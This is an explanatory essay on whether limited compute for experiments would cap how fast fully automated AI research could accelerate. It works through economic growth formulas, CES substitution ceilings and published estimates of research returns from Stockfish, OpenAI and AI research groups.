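# Experiments as a limit on how fast automated AI research could speed up

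## What does AI research need besides researchers?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to think of better ways to build and train AI models, write the code, test the ideas and interpret the results. AI companies already hand parts of this work to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. If agents come to do all of it, a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. How much faster AI would then improve depends on what else the research needs, which is mainly experiments. An experiment usually means training a model and measuring how well it performs, which takes computing power, or compute, on chips that are scarce and expensive.

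Developers can make AI better by using more compute or by improving the software. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, counts nearly everything except hardware as software in its 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Software progress therefore includes improvements to a model's architecture (how its parts connect), the procedure that trains it, the methods for getting good data, and the extra code that lets a finished model use tools.

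Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. Some software progress is difficult to measure this way. For example, turning a model that only continues a text into a chatbot that answers questions made it far more useful, but it is hard to say how much extra compute would have made it equally useful.

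A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought acknowledges that the fixed stock is a simplification, since companies would keep buying chips. But making chips and building data centres takes time, so it is still useful to ask how far software alone could go before much new hardware arrives.

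### From a proposal to a finished model

When a standard language model processes a word, it can use every word before it in the text. Suppose a researcher proposes that most of the model's layers use only the previous 4,000 words. Making the proposal requires almost no resources, and some of its consequences can be worked out with arithmetic. In a text of 100,000 words, the average word has about 50,000 before it, so the limit cuts the computation spent on earlier words roughly twelvefold in those layers.

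The researcher cannot calculate how much worse the model will get. It may fail to use a fact from page three when processing page ninety, or the few layers that still have access to the whole text may make up for the loss entirely. A trained network's ability depends on billions of numbers that adjust to one another during training, and no theory yet predicts from the design alone how good the result will be. Experienced researchers have hunches about this, some very good, but they can easily disagree.

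So the researcher trains two small models on the same data, one with the change and one without, and compares how well each predicts text that neither was trained on. Each run might take hours on a handful of chips. The comparison tests whether the idea works at all, but one pair of runs seldom settles even that. A small difference can come from the random starting point, and a new design may need different training settings from the old one before the comparison is fair.

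Most developers do not publish details of their research and development, but *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) covers the whole process for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Failed runs were ten times as frequent as ablations, which are runs that remove or alter one component to see what it contributes, but they used less compute per run. A run can fail because of a crash or a bug as well as a bad idea. Nearly 90% of the compute went to 13% of the runs, so the number of experiments a developer runs is a poor guide to how much compute they use.

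If the shorter view does well enough, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger model sizes to see the trend. A small loss of accuracy is acceptable if it shrinks as models grow, but a loss that grows with size could ruin a large model even if it looked harmless in a small one. The researcher then does a bigger confirming run, which people in the industry often call a derisking run. It combines the change with many others that researchers tested separately, to check whether they still help together and whether training stays stable for weeks.

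Only then does the change go into the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Nobody repeats a run that large to measure the effect of one change. The company learns how all the changes perform together, and it has to work out from smaller runs which ones helped.

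OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, describes a similar sequence and adds that a failure at any step can hold up all the rest. The steps include writing the tests used to judge a model and catching bugs during training.

The sequence stays much the same when an AI does the work. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own draft model, a small companion that guesses the next few words so that the large model only has to check them. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's architecture, varying its size, structure and features. It then launched the training run and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Even with an AI in charge, finding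 a better design took hundreds of experiments. Running that many was practical because a draft model is small, but it would not be practical at the scale of GPT-4.5.

In another case, Sol set up and launched part of the training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. This saved labour, but the training run still needed chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* cites an OpenAI employee who said that most of the configuration already existed, and that adapting it would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

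### Four uses for the same chips

An AI company divides its compute among four uses: final training runs for the models it releases, experiments to find out what should go into those models, research agents, and serving customers, which brings in the revenue. The last two are inference, which means running a trained model. Every word an agent writes takes a pass through a large model.

Much the same hardware can do all four jobs, so running agents takes up chips that could be testing the agents' ideas. Chips can move readily between tasks. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and in the following week the chips allocated to models of that class for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Those chips moved from one kind of training to another, and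 the figures do not cover a move from experiments to agents. But reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to generate the attempts that training then rewards, so the hardware is unlikely to prevent such a move.

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute among these uses, and most figures are estimates. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference. These totals come from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they rest partly on projections for the end of that year. Epoch AI also estimated that the final training runs for released models cost roughly $500 million in total, or about 10% of the spending on research and development compute.

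That case covers one company in one year. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those disclosures with estimates for the models the two companies had released. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) provides a fourth case, Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The figures for Olmo 3 are hours of chip time, as reported by its developers.

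| Developer or model | Period | Compute for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | whole project | 13.2 million chip-hours | 11% |

MiniMax looks like the outlier, but its figure depends heavily on the cost of training a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. When Denain and Wu excluded the Hailuo models from the count of final runs, the share fell to about 12%. They also warn that the company figures measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs or while someone looks for a bug, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

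The other 90% or so includes experiments, generating synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and training models that are never released, although Cunningham and colleagues label it all as experiments. The Olmo 3 accounts allow a rough estimate of experiments' share. Of about 13.2 million chip-hours, development took 6.85 million and the final runs took 1.49 million, and most of the remaining 4.9 million appears to have gone on generating data. On those numbers, experiments used about half of the total, still more than four times as much as the final runs. A frontier company may well divide its computing differently, but there is no public breakdown.

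None of these estimates separates out research agents, which mattered little in 2024 but matter more now. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the model's general release on 9 July, states that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the final one. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would barely reduce the supply of chips for experiments, or from 0.3% to 30%, which would reduce it a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the same sentence, found no data on what any company spends running research agents, and assumed in their calculations that it was still small compared with the cost of researchers and experiments.

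The agents' share of computing power may not stay small for long. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured researchers' use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, which are only a loose guide to the number of chips involved. Still, anything that takes 1% of a fixed stock of chips and doubles every month will take about a third of the stock after five months. For now, growth in the stock eases the competition for chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock would by definition not be growing, so the competition would not ease in this way.

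AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company with automated research would use only 5 to 10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for large experiments. These figures are guesses, but even people who expect automation to go very fast gave experiments several times as much compute as the AI researchers.

### The dispute in plain terms

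Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can stand in for the other, and complements if a shortage of one limits the value of having more of the other. In a bakery, bakers and mixers are substitutes because the bakers can knead by hand if the mixer breaks. Bakers and ovens are complements, so a tenth baker adds very little bread when the only oven is already full. Many real pairs are somewhere in between, and the relationship can change over time, as when ten idle bakers work out a better way to load the oven.

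The two inputs to AI research are cognitive labour (the thinking, coding and planning done by people or AI systems) and experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas). Automation would make cognitive labour far more abundant. If the two inputs are substitutes, progress could speed up almost without limit even on a fixed stock of chips. If they are strong complements, the extra researchers would soon be waiting for compute to run their experiments. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, which is consistent with the inputs being complements but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

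Sceptics about a software intelligence explosion argue that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to know what works, and experiments take compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. The sceptics accept that a vast workforce of AI researchers could use compute better than people do, but only up to a point, after which adding more researchers would not help. They also expect the pace of progress to fall eventually if the number of chips is fixed, because the easy discoveries come first and each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

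In a first reply, the advocate concedes part of this. Eventually every experiment will be about as efficient as anyone can make it, and adding researchers will no longer speed up progress. But progress may still be very fast at that point. If the AI researchers had already raised the pace to many times today's before they ran out of ways to improve their experiments, and could then hold it there for a while, AI could change enormously without any new chips. On this view, a limit on speed may well exist, and the important question is how high it is. Economists have a standard formula for estimating this.

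## When would automated research accelerate itself?

The formula economists use to model how experiments limit progress extends a simpler one that leaves out this limit. The economist Charles Jones introduced the simpler formula in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software, in the case where AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But each improvement takes more work than the last, so progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of work each improvement requires.

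In a toy example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the two researchers need three months and the four who follow need four and a half, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has doubled too.

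### The formula

Jones's formula, usually called a law of motion, is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. Dividing the second by the first gives a growth rate, so the left-hand side might be 5% a month. E is research effort, which in the simplest version means the amount of work that researchers do. The other symbols are constants:

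- θ (theta) sets the overall pace.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, then once efficiency has doubled, the same effort produces only half the growth rate.
- λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add effort at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 41% more, because people who work in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

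The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If c is the stock of chips and A is the efficiency with which they run AI researchers, then E = c × A, and twice the efficiency means twice the researchers. Putting this into the formula gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × (cA)^λ = θc^λ × A^(λ−β)

Neither θ nor c changes, so the growth rate now depends only on A. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. Research therefore accelerates itself when λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to r being above 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

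Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, because λ then equals r. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and at r = 0.83, it takes about 12% longer. The table shows the cumulative effect if the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

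| r | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 days | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.83 | 1.6 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |

At r = 1.5, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within three and a half months, which is impossible. At some point r has to fall, because there must be a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, though Forethought sees no good reason to think this point is close to the level of the first fully automated researchers.

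In the bottom row, an r of 0.83 means that progress is slowing down, but the software still gets a thousand times better in a year and a half. This is because r determines whether progress speeds up, while the amount of improvement also depends on how fast progress was at the start.

The strength of the effect also depends on β and λ separately. Forethought sets λ rather than β to 1, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. At r = 1.5, this ratio is 79% instead of 71%, but the threshold is the same either way.

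### Estimates from past research

AI has not yet fully automated research in any field, so estimates of r have to come from research done by people. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the formula holds only if efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For example, if effort grew by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, r would be 1.5. This means r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

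Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that the shortcut can be badly wrong. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers regularly measure how many rating points it has gained. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings of computing time, counting roughly 100 points as a doubling of speed, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 onwards. They measured effort by the number of tests finished each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes.

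They then fitted β and λ to the two series, using a statistical model that allowed for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it started using a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit had a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is weak evidence against acceleration, because r is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold. The shortcut would instead have given an r of 2.4, since tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%.

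The Stockfish data do at least show a link between effort and progress. If the number of tests made no difference, a fit this good would occur only about 0.4% of the time. But people may run more tests when a project looks promising, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that.

Erdil and colleagues had much less data on four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best plan within limits such as a budget) and SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once. For each, they had only one average growth rate, covering between four and 21 years, and they measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject. They started from a deliberately vague assumption, a 90% chance that r was between 0.03 and 37, and updated it using that growth rate. The resulting ranges are much narrower but still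 wide. The central estimate is above 1 in all four fields, but the whole 90% range is above 1 only for SAT solvers. The SAT solver result also depends on a rough inference. A study had reported that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues translated this into a doubling every two years, the traditional pace of hardware.

For comparison, Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the whole US economy, using the productivity data that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had used in 2020. They got about 0.25, while Bloom's group had got about 0.32. Both figures are far below those for software. But the data are a weak basis for estimating r, because research and productivity both rose so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that λ and β are very hard to separate. For that purpose, the 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three. Erdil and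 colleagues could not rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from estimates like these and adjust them. Algorithms in general improved by about 28% a year while the number of people working on them grew by roughly 7%, which would make r about 4. For computer vision, they use Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4. They argue that the measured efficiency gains leave out improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier models lacked. Including either could plausibly double r. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4.

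They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips grew throughout the period the data cover but would not grow during a software intelligence explosion. Some of researchers' past success may have come from running more and larger experiments, and each new scale of computing may also have made new easy discoveries possible. Eth and Davidson chose the size of the cut by judgement. It matters because their original range was entirely at or above the threshold, while the new one falls on both sides of it.

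Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made two kinds of estimate. One measured effort by the number of published papers and gave central values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models. All three values had wide ranges of uncertainty.

The other estimate uses OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Its growth rates imply that each year staff grew about 2.3-fold, compute about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training language models threefold. It gives compute two-thirds of the weight because that was roughly compute's share of research spending. These numbers give an r of about 0.96.

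The estimates differ in what they count as effort, and above all in whether they count compute:

| Estimate | Measure of effort | r | Was growth in compute counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues: Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Yes, indirectly, because tests use it |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | No |
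| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | No |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | No |
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Not separately |
| Forethought: AI software | Mostly numbers of researchers | 1 to 4 | No |
| The same, with chips fixed | As above | 0.5 to 2 | No, but adjusted for by judgement |
| Ho and Whitfill: three fields of AI | Papers | Above 1 in each | No |
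| OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 | Yes |

### How far to trust the numbers

Ho and Whitfill criticize their own data. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses shortcuts between layers that were first developed for computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips similarly leaves out the academic work the company builds on. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But adding every paper on computer vision would include a lot of work that never helped language models, and nobody knows how much compute academics used over the years.

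The measures of progress are no better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that existing estimates for language models assume software gets about three times as efficient each year. The author now guesses ten times, with an 80% range of two to 50. If we put those figures into the OpenAI calculation and change nothing else, the central estimate rises from 0.96 to 2, with a range of 0.6 to 3.4. That range extends well to either side of the threshold, even without counting errors in the measurement of effort.

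The same article gives a reason to think that r has been overestimated. Some algorithmic advances help much more in large training runs than in small ones. As companies scaled up their training, the gains from these advances grew, which would look like a stream of new discoveries even if researchers had found nothing new. Crediting all of these gains to research effort would overstate what researchers could achieve with the same chips. On balance, the author became less convinced that a software intelligence explosion is likely, but did not rule it out.

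The existing measurements also don't match the quantity in the formula. The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that A is the efficiency of running AI researchers, which determines how many of them fit on the chips. But the vision data measure the efficiency of training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task. More efficient training can still help, because a company can use it to make smarter researchers instead of more of them, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little, although they would count as infinite effort in the formula.

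The formula also sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and people only think of some ideas after seeing the results of earlier experiments. Jones designed the formula for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an automated AI company might increase its research effort a thousandfold in a few years.

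### Where the experiments went

The most serious omission for this question is the compute needed for experiments. The derivation above assumes that chips are used only to run AI researchers, who never need any to test their ideas. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and says that the simple model will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot and better software does little to reduce the compute they need.

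The OpenAI figures show how much difference this can make. If we measured effort by staff alone, efficiency would have grown 1.3 times as fast as effort, and r would be comfortably above the threshold. Counting compute as well lowers r to 0.96. The staff-only figure is higher because it includes the progress that extra chips made possible but doesn't count those chips as effort.

We have to be careful about applying any of these estimates to a fixed stock of chips. Those that count authors or papers come from periods when compute was also growing, so they need some reduction, as Eth and Davidson recognised. The OpenAI estimate of 0.96 already includes compute, so it describes the return when staff and chips grow together. If only staff grew, the return would be lower than 0.96, because only part of the research effort would be increasing.

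Stockfish is the oddest case because the study measures effort by counting experiments, yet people often cite it as evidence about the returns to researchers. The number of tests partly reflects developers' thinking, since a test usually begins with a developer's idea, but it also depends on how many machines are available to play the games. An r of 0.83 therefore means that doubling the number of tests, over time, makes the program about 1.8 times as efficient. Applying this to automated research assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers would also double the number of experiments, which the sceptics deny would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Testing their argument requires a formula that treats researchers and experiments as separate inputs.

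## How much would a fixed supply of experiments cap the speed?

Economists often model two separate inputs with the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. They mostly use it to relate the output of a factory or a country to its workers and machines. In AI research, it combines experimental compute, K, and cognitive labour, L, into a single amount of research effort, Y:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

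To simplify the arithmetic, we measure K, L and Y relative to today, so each starts at 1. α (alpha) then shows how much compute matters at the start. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute raises research effort by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour.

ρ (rho) describes how well one input can stand in for the other. Economists often give the same information as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. The borderline case, with σ at 1 and ρ at 0, is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), in which more labour always helps, though less and less.

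### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose K stays at 1 while AI makes labour more and more abundant. If ρ is −0.4, then L^ρ is 1/L^0.4, which falls to 0.4 with ten times the labour and 0.06 with a thousand times. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). At α = 0.5 that limit is about 5.7, so even unlimited labour would produce less than six times today's research effort with today's chips.

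The table shows research effort at α = 0.5 with compute fixed:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a thousand times the labour, the speed reaches 86% of its ceiling at ρ = −0.4 but less than 2% at ρ = −0.1. The ceiling of 1,024 at ρ = −0.1 is therefore a poor guide to what a real company could do.

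Forethought treats Y as the pace of software progress, which is correct only if λ, the benefit of adding effort in parallel, is 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 5.7 on effort becomes a ceiling of 2.4 on speed. The ceiling on effort is also proportional to K, so a company that switched half of its chips for experiments to running AI researchers would halve it.

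The ceiling is quite sensitive to α, which Forethought describes as less important and sets to 0.5 throughout. Cunningham and colleagues point out that compute's share of research spending is an estimate of α, because a company that spends efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its contribution. Ho and Whitfill put this share at about two-thirds for OpenAI. In an online discussion, Whitfill cited a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would make the share 59%. At ρ = −0.2, an α of 59% lowers the ceiling from 32 to 14, and an α of two-thirds lowers it to 7.6.

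### Why progress would later slow down

A cap on effort would not hold progress at a fast but steady pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. With Y in place of E, the law of motion is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × Y^λ

Growth in Y can offset the decline in A^(−β) until Y is close to its ceiling, after which nothing offsets it.

For example, suppose that algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, that β and λ are both 1, and that a company with ρ = −0.4 gets unlimited AI researchers overnight. At first, its software's efficiency grows 5.7 times as fast as before. After nine months, the software is 5.7 times as efficient as it was at the start, a gain that would have taken 19 months at the old rate. By then growth has fallen back to the old rate, and from then on it is slower than before automation. About two years and seven months after automation, the software is no better than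 if efficiency had kept tripling every year. The comparison is a little unfair to automation, because today's pace depends on buying more chips every year, and this company cannot buy any.

In general, growth returns to its original rate once efficiency has risen by a factor equal to the ceiling raised to the power r, where r is the returns to research. With a ceiling of 5.7, efficiency rises 5.7-fold by then if r is 1 and 32-fold if r is 2. A low ceiling therefore still allows a burst of progress, which is larger when r is higher.

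### When an explosion is still possible

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function into the law of motion and let the number of AI researchers grow in step with the efficiency of the software. They then asked when the growth rate would rise without limit. The answer depends on σ:

- **If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1.** Labour can stand in for compute, so the fixed supply of compute stops mattering in the long run. This is the same condition as in the model without experiments.
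- **If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1−α).** More labour always helps, but only part of the research effort is growing.
- **If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough.** Effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

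In the Cobb-Douglas case with K fixed at 1, Y is L^(1−α), and L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ(1−α)−β), which rises with A only if λ(1−α) is larger than β. Since r is λ/β, r must be above 1/(1−α), or above 2 if α is 0.5.

This threshold applies when r is estimated from data on staff and compute combined, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI. That estimate gives compute two-thirds of the weight, so its threshold is 3. If software efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the estimate would rise to 2, which is still below the threshold, although the top of the range, 3.4, is above it. Eth and Davidson halve r to allow for fixed chips, which has much the same effect as doubling the threshold.

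The sharp line at σ = 1 is misleading in practice, though, because it is based on what happens as labour goes to infinity, not on how long progress would speed up or how far it would get. At σ = 0.99, an explosion is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's sense, but the ceiling at α = 0.5 is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, times today's effort, which is too high to affect any company.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking instead about the local elasticity, which is the percentage by which progress rises when AI gets 1% better. In their view, whether progress is accelerating at a given moment depends only on this elasticity. They think nobody knows what the full function combining people, AI and experiments looks like, because it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI researchers differ from human ones. Substitutability matters because it determines how fast the elasticity falls as research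 runs short of experiments.

In the CES function, with AI doing all the research and α at 0.5, progress is accelerating at a given moment if r is above 1 + L^(−ρ). The table shows how this requirement grows:

| ρ | r needed at today's labour | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
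| −0.4 | 2 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 17 |

Forethought argues that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 is small while labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, and becomes large at around 100,000 times. This seems to understate the difference at 1,000 times. Research effort at −0.2 is already a third of what it is at 0 (the Cobb-Douglas case), and r would have to be 5 instead of 2 for progress to keep accelerating. Few estimates of r are that high. With a lower r, research could still be much faster than today, but it would have stopped speeding up.

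### The argument from factories

The best-known case for a low ceiling is in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI thinks research needs data from experiments as well as researchers. If researchers were the only input, it would consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not. Its evidence is that, of the fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three to four times a year. This suggests that compute matters, but as Epoch AI acknowledges, it doesn't show that compute and researchers are complements, since a Cobb-Douglas function would produce the same pattern.

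Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between workers and capital (machines and buildings) was about 0.7. According to Epoch AI, that value would make an explosion "fizzle out" before software became ten times as efficient.

Epoch AI does not show the calculation, and Forethought, which rounds the estimate to ρ = −0.4, was unsure where the factor of ten came from. The example above may explain it. With a ceiling of 5.7 and an r of 1, growth returns to its original rate once software is 5.7 times as efficient, which is less than ten. But with an r of 2, the same ceiling would allow a 32-fold improvement, so σ alone cannot support the claim.

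The figure of 0.7 comes from a 2014 draft. The published version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 5. Their method relies on wages differing between parts of the United States while machines cost much the same everywhere. Using census records of more than 180,000 factories at a time, they found that factories in areas with 10% higher wages used about 3 to 5% more capital per worker, so σ for a single factory was 0.3 to 0.5. Higher wages also shift business towards factories that rely more on machines, and adding this effect gives the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

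More recent models of AI research still use numbers from the wider economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and uses 0.61 as a baseline. That figure describes how well one research task can replace another. The compute in Tadepalli's model runs the AI researchers, and the model leaves out compute for experiments, so 0.61 does not measure the experiment bottleneck.

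Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming that research requires, without dramatically accelerating science. This is consistent with research tasks being complements, but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it is only weak evidence that the same is true of research effort as a whole and experiments. Epoch AI does not rule out that AI research is an unusual case with a σ of 1 or more, but thinks the default expectation should be that an explosion is unlikely.

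### How well the estimate carries over

σ is hard to estimate even in manufacturing. When an industry starts to use more machines per worker, machines may have become cheaper, or someone may have invented a technique that favours machines. Data on past inputs, outputs and prices cannot separate these two causes without further assumptions. Oberfield and Raval's comparison of local wages is a good attempt to solve this problem, and they got similar results when they used differences in climate and local industry to isolate wage differences unrelated to technology. But estimates from the other studies they list, which cover manufacturing and whole economies, range from 0.5 to 1.6, and the highest would give no ceiling. Forethought was told that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100.

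It is also unclear why estimates from factories should apply to AI research. AI researchers routinely test ideas on small models, whereas a washing machine factory would learn little from building a machine a thousandth of the usual size. The factory estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, while automation may make workers smarter and faster as well. Forethought thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible for AI research, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so it puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. It bases this judgement on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, and sceptics could disagree with it.

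#### Short run and long run

Forethought's most interesting objection comes from the economist Charles Jones, who also devised the law of motion. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003), Jones noted that most studies find σ is below 1. But the American economy grew steadily while equipment kept getting cheaper, which seems to require a σ of exactly 1.

Jones's solution is that each production technique suits a particular mix of inputs. An existing technique used with a very different mix gets little out of the extra input, so σ is low in the short run. Over time, people find techniques that suit the new mix. Jones showed that if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but not extremely rare, the best available techniques together behave like a Cobb-Douglas function.

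For AI research, this would mean that if millions of AI researchers suddenly became available, a shortage of experiments would limit them at first, but they would then reorganise the research around what they have plenty of. Forethought adds that AI researchers who think fast could do this in days or weeks, while an economy takes decades. It also argues that the CES function models research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, although there may be several routes to better AI, and companies will take whichever needs the fewest experiments.

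This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed ceiling would hold for long, but the argument has gaps. In Jones's model, new techniques come from research, and finding a better way to do AI research may itself take many experiments. Jones was also explaining growth in which capital per worker kept rising, whereas automation would give AI research far more labour per chip. We can't assume that good techniques are as easy to find when labour is growing faster than capital.

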